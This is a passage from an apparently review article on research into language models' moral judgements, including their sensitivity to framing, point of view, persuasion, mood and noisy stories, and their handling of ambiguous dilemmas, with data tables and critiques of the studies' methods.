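| DeepSeek V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

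OpenHermes agreed with people least often on the original dilemmas, yet its consequentialist and emotional shifts matched theirs best. This is possible because a shift measures only how much a detail changes the verdict. Suppose 30 per cent of people would kill the leader to save strangers, as in the original, and 60 per cent would do so to save their family. A model that chooses to kill him 50 per cent of the time in the original and 80 per cent in the family version disagrees with people at the start but shifts by the same 30 points. If it chose to kill him 30 per cent of the time in both versions, it would match people on the original but miss the shift.

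We are less certain how much the two differ in practice. With at most 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 before we can confidently distinguish it from chance, and only three of the 18 correlations in the table do.

Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to control the shifts in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the model's internal activity on the original dilemmas from its activity on the variations, which left a pattern associated with the added detail. Adding this pattern while the model was answering made the shifts larger, and subtracting it removed or reversed them. The method lowered the model's scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points. A developer could use it to make a model more or less responsive to family ties, but would first have to decide how responsive the model should be.

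### Judging responsibility and acting on it

A detail can affect one kind of judgement a model makes but not another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tests this with two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The researchers tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

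On a five-point scale of how responsible B was for the habit, people averaged 4.42 and the 19 model configurations 4.43. When B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, both people and models rated B less responsible for the disease and for missing out on the kidney, but hardly less responsible for the habit. So the detail mostly affected the same judgements in models as in people.

The models and people differed over who should get the kidney. Given a choice between A, B and a random decision, 67.6 per cent of people chose A. Model configurations with reasoning chose A 9.4 per cent of the time, and those without it 24.7 per cent. Nearly all configurations usually chose the random decision. Llama 4 Scout was an exception and almost always chose A. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people's answers, but it chose B in about 20 per cent of trials, compared with 3.2 per cent for people.

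The model configurations considered it more unfair than people did to decide by B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale against people's 3.9. In most passages of their written reasoning, models that held B highly responsible but still chose at random acknowledged that responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. This is a coherent moral position, since one can blame a smoker for his illness without thinking that he should lose his place in the queue. But anyone who tested only the models' judgements of responsibility would have predicted their recommendations wrongly.

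The models' ratings of responsibility and fault also fell sharply when B had no access to information about the risk, while people's barely changed. Among the configurations without reasoning, the share choosing A fell from 37.4 per cent when B knew the risk to 12.6 per cent when B had no way of finding out. Under Malle's theory of human blame, people should blame B less for a harm that B could not foresee. The language models fit that theory better than people did here, so their differences from average human opinion are not always mistakes.

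A few models responded when the effect of the patient's habit changed. In the hip case, smoking had not caused B's disease but would complicate the operation, which gave a reason to expect less benefit from treating B. Claude Haiku without reasoning gave A the treatment in 85 per cent of these trials, though it had always chosen at random in the kidney and lung cancer cases. Across all the models, however, the increase in choices of A was not statistically significant.

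### When only the telling changes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how stable models' moral judgements are, using 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum that was one source of Delphi's training data. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's typical language. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

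Four models said whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. The researchers counted a flip when the answer differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The table gives the flip rates, and its last column gives the share of posts on which the three original runs did not all agree.

| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Disagreement with itself |
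|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little more than repetition does. Their comparison understates the effect of the edits, because the last column counts a post if *any* of three runs differs, while a flip compares a single new run with the majority of those three. If a model gives its usual verdict on a post nine times out of ten, three runs will fail to agree 27 per cent of the time, but a fourth will differ from their majority only about 12 per cent of the time. Chance should therefore cause fewer flips than the last column suggests, and surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. The evidence is clearest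 for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate is higher than even its figure in the last column.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since a forum post gives one side of a quarrel, whereas the same events in the third person read like a neutral report. But that difference seems very unlikely to justify changing nearly a quarter of the verdicts. However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva say in one place that they tailored the instructions to each format and in another that the instructions were identical. If they did tailor them, the different instructions may have caused some of the changes.

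Verdicts blaming only the other party were the most stable, flipping 8.9 per cent of the time across the four models. Verdicts blaming everyone flipped 50.6 per cent of the time. These are often close cases, where a small influence can change the answer. Even so, 58 per cent of all flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

Persuasion edits are harder to assess because they add information. One narrator had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. His confidence might be a sign that he doesn't take her objection seriously, but the new sentence adds no facts about what he did when she asked for the tea.

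Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left 100 posts unchanged and altered only the instructions. When they asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after, 13 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 30 per cent of Qwen2.5's changed. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing directions, changed 11 per cent of Claude's verdicts and 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's. Because the posts stayed the same, no fact about the quarrels could justify these changes. The rates are not directly comparable with those in the table because this sample had equal numbers of each kind of verdict and so contained more close cases.

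Longer reasoning did not remove the problem. On a larger sample with the same balance of verdicts, flip rates for four reasoning models ranged from 17.2 per cent for o3-mini to 22.9 per cent for QwQ-32B. These models re-examined their conclusions most often on the cases with the least stable verdicts, perhaps because those cases were hard.

### Moods and emotions

An unrelated mood should not affect a verdict either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* describes an experiment in which models read a short passage about something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before answering a moral question. The researchers removed passages about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

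The largest reported effect is for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In dilemmas with a clearly better option, unpleasant passages lowered its probability of choosing the act that followed the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. But every kind of passage lowered it, including pleasant ones. Compared with a neutral passage, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by only a little over 10 points in the most affected of the four models tested. Most of the 30-point drop therefore came from putting any passage before the question, not from the passage's unpleasantness.

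Qwen3 4B, another small model, was over 15 points more likely to call everyday acts wrong after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, was mostly unaffected. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Qwen3 4B's written reasoning suggests one cause. After a passage about a messy roommate, the reasoning discussed whether "the user" might now be in a bad mood and what such a person would probably do. The model apparently treated a question about what to do as a request for a prediction. If so, the passage was relevant to that prediction, though not to the question the researchers meant to ask.

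Saim and Jiang added phrases such as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to first-person accounts, and seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. For Qwen3 8B, positive emotions raised the average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less, and people's ratings showed no such systematic pattern.

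The added emotions are sometimes relevant. Some edits had the form "out of anger, I…", which states a motive. Remorse raised the ratings, and a reader might sensibly think better of someone who regrets what they did, though Saim and Jiang call the result paradoxical because remorse is an unpleasant feeling. A general rule that joy makes an act more acceptable is harder to defend. Joy in cutting off a teenage daughter's internet access, for example, could just as well suggest spite.

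Saim and Jiang's test with the contrast sets from ETHICS avoids some of this difficulty because they added the same emotion to all four stories in a group. If the emotion affected every story equally, the reasonable claims would still score higher than the unreasonable ones, but the order reversed in up to 20 per cent of cases. In such a reversal, an emotion unrelated to the anniversary or the infidelity changes which of them seems the better reason for expecting dinner.

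### Finding what matters in a noisy story

Most of these tests use short stories whose writers have already chosen the important facts. In 2025, *Discerning What Matters* compared stories of that kind with messier ones. Six models and some members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Other people then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point.

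With 12 published stories, every model did at least as well as the public on every point. For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories, removed morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three models did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features in these stories. By our calculation from the published estimates, judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the public's 41 per cent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45 per cent and DeepSeek V3's 47 per cent. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from the public.

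The comparison favoured people because the researchers selected the best human answer to each story but used only the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers, whose answers they also selected, did no better than the public. The experiment is good evidence that tidy stories make the models look better, but not that an average person would do better than them.

Some of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion a year later. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) had eight newer models list the relevant features of 1,000 stories, with and without noise. The noise was irrelevant details, unrelated conversations, or emotional passages from the study of distractors. A program converted each feature into numbers representing its meaning, matched it with the most similar feature in the other version,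 and averaged the similarities, but nobody judged whether the lists were good.

Average similarity ranged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. As a baseline, the researchers measured the similarity between lists for unrelated stories, which ranged from 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. All eight models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.1, scored well above their own baselines. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the baseline under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least a severe failure.

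An average similarity score may still miss a small but decisive change in the features a model lists. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean story, and nine of them have matches that score 0.9 in its list for the noisy version. The tenth, that the owner gave permission, is missing from the noisy list, and its nearest match scores 0.6. The average is still 0.87, although the model has left out the one fact that makes the act permissible. Noise often changed the number of features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided the same content, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes.

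The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. In the 2025 study, judges decided whether a model's answer was better than a person's. In the 2026 study, the researchers measured whether a model's answer stayed the same. A model's answers can be perfectly stable and always wrong, for example if it overlooks the standing offer in every version of Ana's story, or answers "harm, fairness and consent" whatever it reads. Kilov and colleagues recognise this when they call stability necessary but not sufficient.

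The stories differed too. The 2025 study removed moral language from its noisy stories, while the 2026 study favoured stories with many morally charged words, which make the relevant features easier to find. The 2026 study also used newer models with a high level of reasoning. We therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the test. The 2026 study did not ask for verdicts either, so it would not detect a model that listed the same features each time but weighed them differently.

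### Recognising what is missing

*Discerning What Matters* also compared how well models and the public identified further information that might affect the judgement. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did better than the public with the published stories, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did with the noisy stories.

Those models had been told to say what was missing, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. Unlike ClarifyDelphi, the models in most of the other tests had little chance to ask questions. Sauter and Schirmer's models had to choose between two acts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed "no verdict", but their four models gave it in only 0.2 per cent of cases when they had to explain themselves before choosing a label. When the models received just the post, with no instructions, 21 per cent of their replies contained no verdict. Some of these replies only offered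 advice, so not all of them were requests for information. Still, a model that always gives a verdict in a test may be following the format rather than showing confidence that it knows enough.

Even when no fact is missing, a model may also need to recognise that a case is evenly balanced. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models descriptions of characters facing 345 serious dilemmas and asked whether each character would find an act acceptable. In one dilemma, taking money from a customer's account without consent would save an employee's job. If the character cares equally about the customer's consent and the employee's job, the correct answer is "ambiguous".

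GPT-5 answered such questions correctly only 24 per cent of the time, worse than guessing among "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". Claude Sonnet 4 got 51 per cent right, and the best of the 14 models, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, got 63 per cent. When the character acknowledged both values but ranked one higher, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both right about 95 per cent of the time. They could follow a character's priorities, but they often assumed a priority when the character had none.

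Lee and colleagues also report that models are less accurate when a character's values change. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on a character's earlier view to 25 per cent on the current one. But the characters in those stories had gone from favouring one value to caring equally about both, so the correct answer was "ambiguous" again. When a character considered a challenge but kept the original view, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. At least for GPT-5, much of the apparent difficulty with changing values may therefore be the same tendency to choose a side in a balanced case.
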